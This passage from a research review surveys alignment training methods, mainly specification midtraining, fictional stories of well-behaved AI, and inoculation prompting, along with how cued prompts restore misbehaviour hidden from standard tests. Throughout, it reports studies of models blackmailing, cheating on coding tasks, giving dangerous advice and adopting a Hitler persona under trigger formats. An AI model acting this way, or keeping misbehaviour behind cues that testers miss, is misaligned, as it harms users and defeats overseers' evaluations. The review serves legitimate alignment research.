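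Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Using the same midtraining documents throughout, Li and colleagues matched ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. On Qwen3-32B, they needed about 60 times less when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times less when they did. These figures don't count the documents, which developers also have to generate and train on. The reduction is most useful when good demonstrations are harder to produce than text about the specification.

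The advantage of midtraining can disappear with enough fine-tuning data. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually brought misalignment close to zero with or without midtraining. Li and colleagues suggest that midtraining may add little after extensive reasoning training, but the test had become too easy to show whether it does. They also ran this comparison only once for each amount of data.

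In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the released fine-tuned models on graduate-level science questions and found that the models had lost some general ability. They attribute the loss to the fine-tuning examples, which trained Qwen to imitate reasoning written by Claude. When they mixed in Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions, most of the lost ability returned and misalignment stayed low.

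### Are the reasons responsible?

A specification with explanations is longer and more detailed than a bare list of rules, so any benefit might come from the added detail rather than the explanations. Li and colleagues tested this with three specifications containing the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third broke them into many subrules and was as long as the one with explanations. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

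Explanations and subrules both lowered misalignment compared with bare rules. Explanations had the clearest advantage in reducing how often the models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. So explanations helped the models apply rules as intended, but more detailed rules also produced much of the overall improvement.

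Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a larger effect when they added reasoning to the example responses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined a chance to misbehave. The situations closely resembled those in the test, but misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions to think about ethics and openness, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples but discussed its values more often in the second. Training on the second set reduced misalignment to about 3%, and increasing the data from roughly 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

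A different dataset did about as well with only 3 million tokens. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to choose between its own goals and good behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, misalignment rose to 19%. The model trained on well-reasoned advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on thousands of correct actions in situations similar to the original test.

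Rewriting a response changes more than its reasons, though, and a much simpler experiment shows that other changes can also affect how a model generalises. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, about 60% of that increase. They have no explanation for the neutral sentence's effect. The sentence about boxes also stated the rule without giving a reason for it.

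An experiment on animal welfare came closer to supporting the view. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on practical advice that either gave animal welfare reasons or replaced them with ordinary practical ones. The model trained on the welfare reasons gave more weight to animals when answering new questions. But replacing the reasons also made the training examples show less concern for animals, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the behaviour either.

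Documents can also change a model's values without arguing for them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as something that capable AI systems and respected institutions naturally have. They deliberately left moral instructions out of the documents. The model then scored 77% on a 26-question test about animals, while a model trained on questions and compassionate answers scored 40%. The document-trained model also showed more concern for humans than a control model trained on documents about dense cities, although the animal documents never mentioned people.

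The document-trained model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other model from 0.19 million, so the difference in their results doesn't show that documents are a better format. But the result suggests that associations between an AI system and a value can generalise to new cases, even without a stated reason. Midtraining on a specification probably benefits from such associations too, because its documents describe a model that holds the values they explain.

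### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

If associations are enough, fictional examples of good AI behaviour should also work. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and the documents give its reasons for rejecting the alternative.

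The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when given two options. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to those in the first group of questions. The second group came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
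| Web text and stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout (15.2% misaligned after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2%) and used about a tenth of the synthetic text. Tice and colleagues did not test RL, and their models were too weak for agentic tasks.

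In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI tried the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 good stories, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad ones. They trained a third copy on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

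On the two-option questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. On five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on good stories and the copy trained on bad stories performed about equally well. The copy trained on good stories blackmailed less, while the one trained on bad stories scored better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

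On every chat test, models trained on either kind of story did at least as well as models trained on none. The OpenAI researchers suggest that even stories of bad behaviour make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which might help it learn good behaviour during RL. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after SFT and DPO, their model trained on stories of bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. If the OpenAI researchers' explanation is right, part of the benefit comes from familiarity with the subject, whatever values the documents promote.

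### Whether the two results conflict

Li and colleagues report a large improvement in agentic behaviour, and OpenAI reports almost none. But the two experiments used different models and documents, and differed in the fine-tuning and RL that followed.

The fine-tuning is probably the most important difference. In the email-agent tests, the documents and the examples each had far less effect alone than together. The OpenAI models never received examples of aligned behaviour, so their training resembles the documents-only condition. Li and colleagues also found that condition to be much weaker, so the results agree on this point.

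The documents also differed. A specification explains general principles and connects them to the model being trained, while the stories show other AI systems making particular choices. However, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment in a Claude model by training it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that follow Anthropic's constitution, followed by generic chat training. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They did this without any examples aimed at the behaviour, so fine-tuning on aligned examples isn't always necessary.

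The effect of RL is harder to assess. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a model in Claude's smaller Haiku class with RL and found that the benefit of the documents persisted. But their RL environments were designed to teach harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. RL on beneficial traits can improve alignment by itself, so the two kinds of RL could easily have opposite effects on what a model learned from documents, and nobody has applied both to the same midtrained model.

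Researchers at Google DeepMind tried the full procedure on a frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, in June 2026. They trained it on documents about a set of positive traits, then on chats in which an assistant showed those traits. They tested it on four tasks unlike the training chats, including a long conversation with a simulated user with delusions and a scenario in which an agent faces a threat to its autonomy. Training on the chats improved behaviour on all four tasks. Training on the documents helped on most and often added to the effect of the chats.

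The documents were difficult to get right. The Google DeepMind team spent weeks without a positive result, and midtraining often caused severe losses in general ability. Starting from a pretrained model, before any chat training, seemed to help. Early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. A trait can also spread too far. After training on examples in which an assistant sensibly asked for clarification, one model responded to "What is 1+1?" by asking for clarification. A single negative result may therefore reflect the particular documents or starting model rather than a failure of the approach.

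### Conflicting examples and further training

The formula at the start predicts that a few examples favouring another rule could outweigh a great deal of explanation. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some midtraining documents described clerks who follow a charter with rules for sharing out the work, and others described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. In the fine-tuning examples, both kinds of clerk would have chosen the same crew.

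When the two motives later favoured different crews, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on profit documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining, and in the reverse experiment profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. The model that had mostly stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

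The email-agent result was less fragile, but it weakened too. When Baines and colleagues reversed the behaviour in 2% of the fine-tuning examples for Qwen2.5-32B, the midtrained model's misalignment rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining. With 20% of the examples reversed, the midtrained model's misalignment reached 67%, the same as before any alignment training.

Another weakness concerns rules that appear only in the documents. The charter had seven rules for choosing a crew, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time without charter documents and 53% with them, while Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This is a problem for the strongest form of the view, that an explanation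 should prepare a model for situations nobody can demonstrate.

In Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after RL without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

Even unrelated training can remove the effect. The advantage of the animal documents over the question-and-answer data fell from 36 points to 6 after training on 2,500 generic chat examples, and was no longer significant after 5,000. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect may have faded, while that of Tice and colleagues lasted, because their starting model had already had chat training.

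The effects of midtraining on a specification lasted longer in a similar test. de la Fuente and Conmy trained the released Qwen3-32B models further on harmless, unrelated questions. At their worst points, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement on the email-agent test, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. They ran this test once, but the difference is large.

### Model size and the amount of text

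Most of these experiments provide little evidence about scale because each used only one model size. One organisation trained 6.9B models on the stories, and another trained a model the size of o4-mini. Their later training and tests also differed, so the weaker result on the more capable model is not evidence that the effect shrinks with size. Li and colleagues used an 8B model for the cheese experiment and two 32B models for the email agent, so size changed along with the task.

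Baines and colleagues provide the best comparison. Midtraining had no effect on Gemma 3 4B at any amount they tried, up to 50 million tokens, but it did affect the 12B and 27B models from the same family. This suggests that a model must reach a certain size before such documents influence its choices. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning data with conflicting examples still removed most of the charter's influence at 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters.

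A second experiment shows how easily the effects of model size and amount of data can be confused. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with unusual rules. Fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of the rules, and four others appeared only in the documents. In one version of the experiment, larger models received more documents, from about 22 million tokens for the smallest model to 198 million for the largest. In the other, every model received 40 million tokens. The table shows how often the models used the undemonstrated rules before and after fine-tuning on the larger set of examples.

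| Model | More documents for larger models | Same documents for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 47.7% → 9.2% | 39.1% → 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.6% → 24.2% | 49.2% → 26.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110B | 74.6% → 49.6% | 40.6% → 10.5% |

In the first version, larger models seem to retain the rules better, but with equal documents the largest model ends up barely ahead of the smallest. More text alone wasn't enough, since the 12B model did no better with 40 million tokens than with 22 million. The largest model also comes from a different family and uses only 12 billion of its parameters per token. Each result comes from a single training run.

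The evidence that additional documents help a model of a given size is more consistent. In the charter experiment, more documents generally strengthened the intended motive when the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept falling as they increased the constitution documents to 350 million tokens, although their smaller datasets also differed somewhat in content. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

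## The view that conditioning hides a behaviour without removing it

Training a model on documents before fine-tuning can influence what it learns from ambiguous examples. Inoculation prompting is meant to have a similar effect using a one-sentence instruction that requests the unwanted trait and appears only in training. Developers can use it on data that teaches both useful and unwanted behaviour, such as working code with security holes.

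Sceptics accept that conditioning makes the unwanted behaviour rarer, but they argue that the model has only learned when to show it, so a prompt that resembles the training context can bring it back. They raise the same objection to the more familiar remedies of mixing bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards.

### Why one instruction might be enough

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in capitalised Spanish, then tested it on unrelated chat questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered these in capitalised Spanish too. When training included an instruction to answer in Spanish, it answered the chat questions in English but often kept the capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

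The two traits can appear in different answers. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, the model later spoke Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably spoke French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's default behaviour. SFT minimises −log p(y | c, x), so an answer that the model already expects causes only a small update. As a simplification, suppose the model makes one yes-or-no choice about each trait and gives probability p to the choice in the training data. The gradient of −log p with respect to the log-odds of that choice has size 1 − p. If Spanish and capitals each start with a probability of 0.001, and the instruction raises only the probability of Spanish, to 0.95,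 then the gradient for Spanish falls from 0.999 to 0.05 while the gradient for capitals stays at 0.999.

| Training prompt | Push towards Spanish | Push towards capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 0.05 | 0.999 |

Training then changes the model's use of capitals a great deal and its language very little.

If this is right, only prompts that call up the trait should work, and the results mostly fit this prediction. For a model trained on insecure code, prompts that described malice or hidden errors worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also built a working prompt from scratch by teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". In a second round of training, on capitalised Spanish answers, "You are Bob" held back Spanish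 about as well as a direct instruction to use Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

This explanation does not show which rule the model will learn when training pushes it towards capitals. It could learn to use them everywhere, or only when told to speak Spanish. Both rules fit the training data equally well because the instruction appears in every example. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction did reduce the use of capitals somewhat, but Tan and colleagues could not identify why.

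### Results on less artificial data

The main practical use is against emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model broadly harmful. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. Tan and colleagues found that a single training prompt telling the model it was malicious greatly reduced this effect for three datasets: one of insecure code, one of cheating on tasks, and one of only unusual tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, probably because the prompt described general malice rather than insecure code.

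Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in an independent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, looked more closely at whether a model still learns the useful part of the data. They used four settings:

- code that passes the one visible test but fails on other inputs
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience goes with a high score
- mathematics help that always agrees with the user
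- persuasive but toxic replies to online posts

Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings and mostly preserved the useful skill. Even when every coding example contained a cheating solution, Qwen2-7B solved more problems correctly after training than before with two of the four instructions tried. It could still learn format and syntax from those solutions.

The results also support the proposed mechanism. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This pattern did not hold for the Qwen2-7B base model, which didn't follow the instructions. Small wording changes also mattered. In the mathematics setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Preliminary tests in two settings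 suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

Unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid a certain programming language, worked much worse than relevant ones. Wichers and colleagues concluded that a difference between training and test prompts could not alone explain their results.

### Any fixed prompt can confine a trait

Riché and Warncke dispute that conclusion. They repeated experiments from both papers and added training prompts unrelated to the traits, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In one experiment, the training answers were playful and in French. Training with a fixed irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed some traits when they tested the model without that prompt. Because such a prompt can't make playfulness or French less surprising, the model must have learned to show the traits when the prompt is present, which is conditionalisation.

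A fixed inoculation prompt can have the same effect, and it then suppresses wanted traits as well. To avoid this, Riché and Warncke replaced the single prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that the model had no fixed pattern to associate with the behaviour. In the last three rows of the table, the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment, and the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour in the data.

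| Training data | One fixed inoculation prompt | Many rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| French and playful | Suppressed both traits | Most of the French returned, playfulness rose slightly |
| Spanish and capitals | Suppressed both traits | Wanted trait partly returned, unwanted trait rose too |
| Bad medical advice | Suppressed both traits | Most of the wanted trait returned, little protection remained |
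| Insecure code | One of two prompts reduced misalignment | No protection remained |
| Cheating on tasks | Both prompts reduced misalignment | Most of the protection disappeared |

The reworded prompts still ask for the unwanted trait, but in the three misalignment experiments they mostly protected the model less well than the fixed prompt did. This suggests that much of the original benefit came from the fixed wording, and that making the trait unsurprising doesn't fully explain it.

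Even an ordinary change of system prompt between training and testing can look like a successful treatment for misalignment. Riché and Warncke trained Qwen on insecure code with its default system prompt, then tested it with a different but equally bland one. Misalignment fell significantly without any inoculation.

Conditionalisation doesn't always happen. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more strongly. Riché and Warncke used weaker models than some of the original experiments did, and trained only once for each result. They say the amount of the published benefit that comes from conditionalisation varies greatly between setups, but they cannot tell how large it is.

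### Misbehaviour that returns

If a trait depends on the training context, parts of that context should bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this for several remedies. They asked models a standard set of open questions, first in the usual form and then with a cue from the training data, such as a related topic or a similar format. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

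| Training | Model | Usual form | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes for other dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

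The strongest evidence for this view comes from diluting the insecure code in the training mixture. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o showed the behaviour 25.0% of the time with the cue, barely more than when it made up 20%. The rate on ordinary questions stayed close to zero throughout.

The evidence that later training hides the behaviour without removing it is much weaker. After training on good chats, there was still a detectable difference between the two kinds of question, but the rate was only 0.41%. The result from the teaching example also didn't hold across models, as GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

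Standard tests can easily miss this kind of failure. If a share q of prompts contains a cue, the overall rate of bad answers is (1 − q)d + qt, where d is the rate without the cue and t is the rate with it. If d is 0.4%, t is 22.3% and one prompt in a thousand contains the cue, the overall rate is 0.42%, almost the same as for a model without the weakness. A tester has to know or guess the cue to see the difference.

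Dubiński and colleagues then tested inoculation by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that told it to be malicious. Misalignment was low without a system prompt, but returned under some system prompts that only asked for directness or truthfulness. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, models were trained on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 that answered personal questions as Hitler would, always in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained models said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used that format. An inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs, but restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The rate also rose under some prompts with the opposite meaning, and under others that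 shared only a few words with the original. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under very similar wording. The range of prompts that restore a behaviour therefore depends heavily on the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues warn against expecting a fixed pattern.

### Similar states inside the model

A prompt with the opposite meaning can restore a behaviour, which is puzzling. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for an explanation in hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the input at each layer of a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on five sets of bad advice, using a prompt about malice as the inoculation. On average, the 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1%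 of the time with the inoculation prompt.

The researchers then tried many other system prompts and recorded the hidden state just before the model began each answer. They measured its cosine similarity to the average hidden state for the training examples, and compared this with how similar the text of the system prompt was to the text of the inoculation prompt, according to a separate language model. They also ran a version of the capital-letters experiment. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how much of the behaviour they restored, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

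| Restored behaviour | Hidden states, 7B | Text, 7B | Hidden states, 14B | Text, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 0.90 | −0.24 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Two prompts can mean different things to a reader and still put the model in a similar state. Developers could find risky prompts by computing this similarity, without waiting for a bad answer. But they need the inoculated training data or the original prompt for comparison, and they still have to think of candidate prompts.

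Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, so the measure may work less well for a new behaviour than their results suggest. They also didn't test whether changing the hidden states changes the behaviour. The similarity might therefore be a sign of whatever restores the behaviour rather than the cause of its return.

### Showing the model what to do without the instruction

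Ordinary inoculation adds a prompt requesting the unwanted trait to every training example, so the model gets no examples of how to behave without that prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes stratified inoculation instead. The developer finds a small set of clean examples (5% of the data in the main experiments) that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The developer then repeats these examples until they make up a quarter of the training set, and pairs them with prompts that don't request the unwanted trait, some neutral, some irrelevant and some forbidding it. All the other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

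The table compares this method with ordinary inoculation on the same 5% of clean data. Scores run from 0 to 100. The wanted trait is scored under a standard assistant prompt, and the unwanted trait's score is an average over six kinds of prompt that do not ask for it. The last column shows scores for models trained on 20 times as many clean examples and nothing else.

| Unwanted trait and model | Wanted trait, ordinary → stratified | Unwanted trait, ordinary → stratified | Unwanted trait, all clean data |
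|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, Mistral 24B | 93.6 → 95.4 | 50.7 → 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9 → 71.2 | 31.1 → 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9 → 81.0 | 21.0 → 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7 → 83.0 | 62.5 → 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice, OLMo 2 32B | 87.9 → 80.1 | 79.1 → 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.9 → 90.2 | 72.9 → 29.7 | 19.7 |

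The unwanted trait fell in every setup, and the wanted trait rose in all but one. Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% after financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% after sports advice and from 29.3% to 10.6% after medical advice.

A developer who already has clean examples could train on those and discard the rest. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this with the same number of training steps, repeating each clean example about 20 times. On average, these models showed less of the unwanted trait than models trained with stratified inoculation, and slightly less of the wanted one. But in the financial setup, 287 of 600 answers were too garbled to score, probably because of the repetition. Stratified inoculation therefore has a smaller advantage over training on clean examples alone than over ordinary inoculation.

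Examples with the unwanted trait do considerable damage if they get into the clean set, but clean examples that receive the inoculation prompt by mistake do little harm. Leaving doubtful cases out of the clean set is therefore safer. The researchers constructed their clean and mixed examples themselves, so they didn't test how well a filter would find clean examples in real data.

After stratified inoculation, a prompt can still elicit the behaviour. With the original inoculation prompt, the model from the capitals setup scored 90.6 for capitals. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the unwanted answers under that prompt with clean ones, the behaviour fell roughly in proportion. In another version, they trained the model to show the trait mainly when a particular password accompanied the instruction. A developer could then delete the password from users' messages to limit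 who can trigger the behaviour, although the model would still have learned it, as the sceptics argue.

### Replacing the prompt with weights

Another repair also supplies the unwanted trait during training, but without a prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use two adapters, the small sets of extra weights also used in LambdaMix. They train the first on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train the second on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less towards it. They discard the first adapter before deployment.

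Inoculation adapters work for traits that no instruction can elicit. In one experiment, the training answers were in French but written in a letter-shifting code that the model could not produce when asked. The researchers wanted the model to learn French without the code. An inoculation prompt failed to stop it from learning the code. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to speak French and did not reliably learn the code, although it never saw a readable French word in training. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model whose refusal to produce it on request makes inoculation prompts ineffective.

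The basic version also left fewer and weaker unintended triggers than inoculation prompting, perhaps because there is no inoculation prompt for the behaviour to become associated with. But it retained less of the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues built two further versions that learn when to apply the first adapter. These kept more of the wanted trait than the basic version, but suppressed less of the unwanted one and left more triggers. Across nine setups, the three versions gave better trade-offs on average than prompting and the other methods tested, but the confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the improvement is.

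### Giving a new token its meaning in advance

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, kept the prompt but replaced its ordinary words with an invented token. An ordinary instruction shares words and associations with many other prompts, which may be why so many other prompts can restore the behaviour. A new token has no such associations, but this also means it can't elicit the unwanted trait. The researchers therefore gave it a meaning by midtraining on documents in which AI systems behave badly in a special context marked by the token and well everywhere else.

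They trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open base model with 120 billion parameters, on about 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. After general chat training, they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the new token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but wasn't trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless traits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

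Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the new token against risky advice and about equally well on the broader tests. The token also didn't confine the behaviours to prompts that contained it. System prompts that described a similar context in ordinary words, without the token, raised risky advice from 21% to as much as 51% and broader misalignment from 17% to as much as 37%.

Some of the benefit may again come from conditionalisation. In control experiments, documents that connected the token with harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment, though by less than the documents about bad behaviour. The effect was strongest at 300 million tokens of special documents and weaker at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that so many examples of bad behaviour may eventually outweigh the statement that it belongs only in one context.

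### Suppression and removal

All these methods can make an unwanted trait rarer under ordinary prompts, but removal is harder to define. Nearly every model can write in capitals when told to, so an inoculated model's ability to do so is little evidence that the trait remains. A better test is to compare the inoculated model with the same model before it was trained on the bad data.

By that standard, the behaviour often remains. In two studies, training added a behaviour that ordinary-looking prompts could elicit. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used gave no such advice under any of the prompts that later restored it, and its rate on the broader tests was 2%. The harmless system prompts that Dubiński and colleagues used did not elicit the behaviour from the original GPT-4.1.

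But conditioning can change a behaviour as well as hide it. Dubiński and colleagues report that even without any remedy, the behaviour of GPT-4o trained on insecure code depended on context, with its rate of misaligned answers rising from 20% to 65% when prompts resembled coding tasks. They think fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its responses to particular contexts, and the remedies mainly reduce the general part. They also found that the remedies often lowered the rate when a cue was present, so the remedies are still worth using.

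Inoculation can weaken or strengthen a model's response to a direct request for the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made the model trained on toxic replies less abusive when asked to be mean. However, it made two of their six models more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, also became more willing to follow harmful requests in general. The Hitler experiment is a more extreme case, in which the inoculation prompt produced the persona far more often than the training format did in models trained without inoculation.

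Even if no tested prompt restored a behaviour, that would not prove the behaviour had been removed. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested kinds of prompt that were absent from training, but they did not search systematically for others that might restore it.

### Model size and training method

There is little evidence on whether hidden behaviour becomes easier or harder to restore as models grow. Kwon and colleagues found the same relation with hidden states at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but two sizes can't establish a trend. The models in the stratified experiments range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but each learned different traits.

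O'Brien and colleagues compared a wider range of model sizes within one family. Their midtraining method had no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters and worked at 120 billion. At 550 billion, it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice. They had tuned the method only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the weaker results at the other sizes may come from unsuitable settings. Experiments with deliberately planted triggers have also given mixed results on the effect of size.

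Most of the evidence for hidden behaviour comes from SFT on answers that the model didn't write. Dubiński and colleagues compared this with SFT on the model's own answers, using trivia questions with deliberately wrong replies. With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Under similar but harmless prompts, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment after training on its own answers. Switching to the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B.

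Training on written reasoning also reduced the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 18.4% of the time after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first, and 3.1% of the time after training on answers that included reasoning. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning and trained on only the final answers, with a rate of 6.3%. The reasoning may help by explaining that the user wants a wrong answer, but that explanation can't account for the whole improvement.

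In RL, the inoculation prompt also influences which answers the model tries. Riché and colleagues point out that a request for bad behaviour can lead the model to explore more of it. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded their 120B model for harmful advice without any protection, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. With midtraining on a mixture of bad behaviours, misalignment stayed close to zero under an ordinary prompt in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

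Inoculation prompting protected better than midtraining once training also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions. Adding such instructions to the test questions made the midtrained models more misaligned. These models had apparently connected bad behaviour with the format, even though the documents tied it to the new token.

The most encouraging RL result comes from Anthropic, which has begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced emergent misalignment from cheating on coding tasks by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production RL setting. That training used the model's own answers and written reasoning, both of which reduced hidden misalignment in the smaller experiments. When Anthropic instead used inoculation with SFT on saved answers, misalignment still spread, especially in agentic tests. The 75% to 90% reduction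 is for behaviour under each test's normal prompt, without the inoculation instruction, so it doesn't show how the model would behave under prompts that resemble its training.

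## Whether the same training spreads in the same way in different models

The evidence for all five views comes mostly from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A developer who applies it to a much larger model has to assume that the same training would have similar effects. If that assumption is wrong, the findings on preference weights, midtraining and inoculation may hold only for the models researchers tested.

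The same training can change two models in the same pattern but by different amounts. Suppose training on honesty raises a small model's scores for accuracy, humility and tact by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a larger model's by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. We could then use the small model's results to predict which traits will change most in the larger model, but not by how much. So far, the pattern looks fairly stable across models, but the size of the changes varies a great deal.

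### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as admitting uncertainty and not moralising at the user, and trained separate copies of a model on one value each. They did this with four base models in two size classes: Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3 30B.

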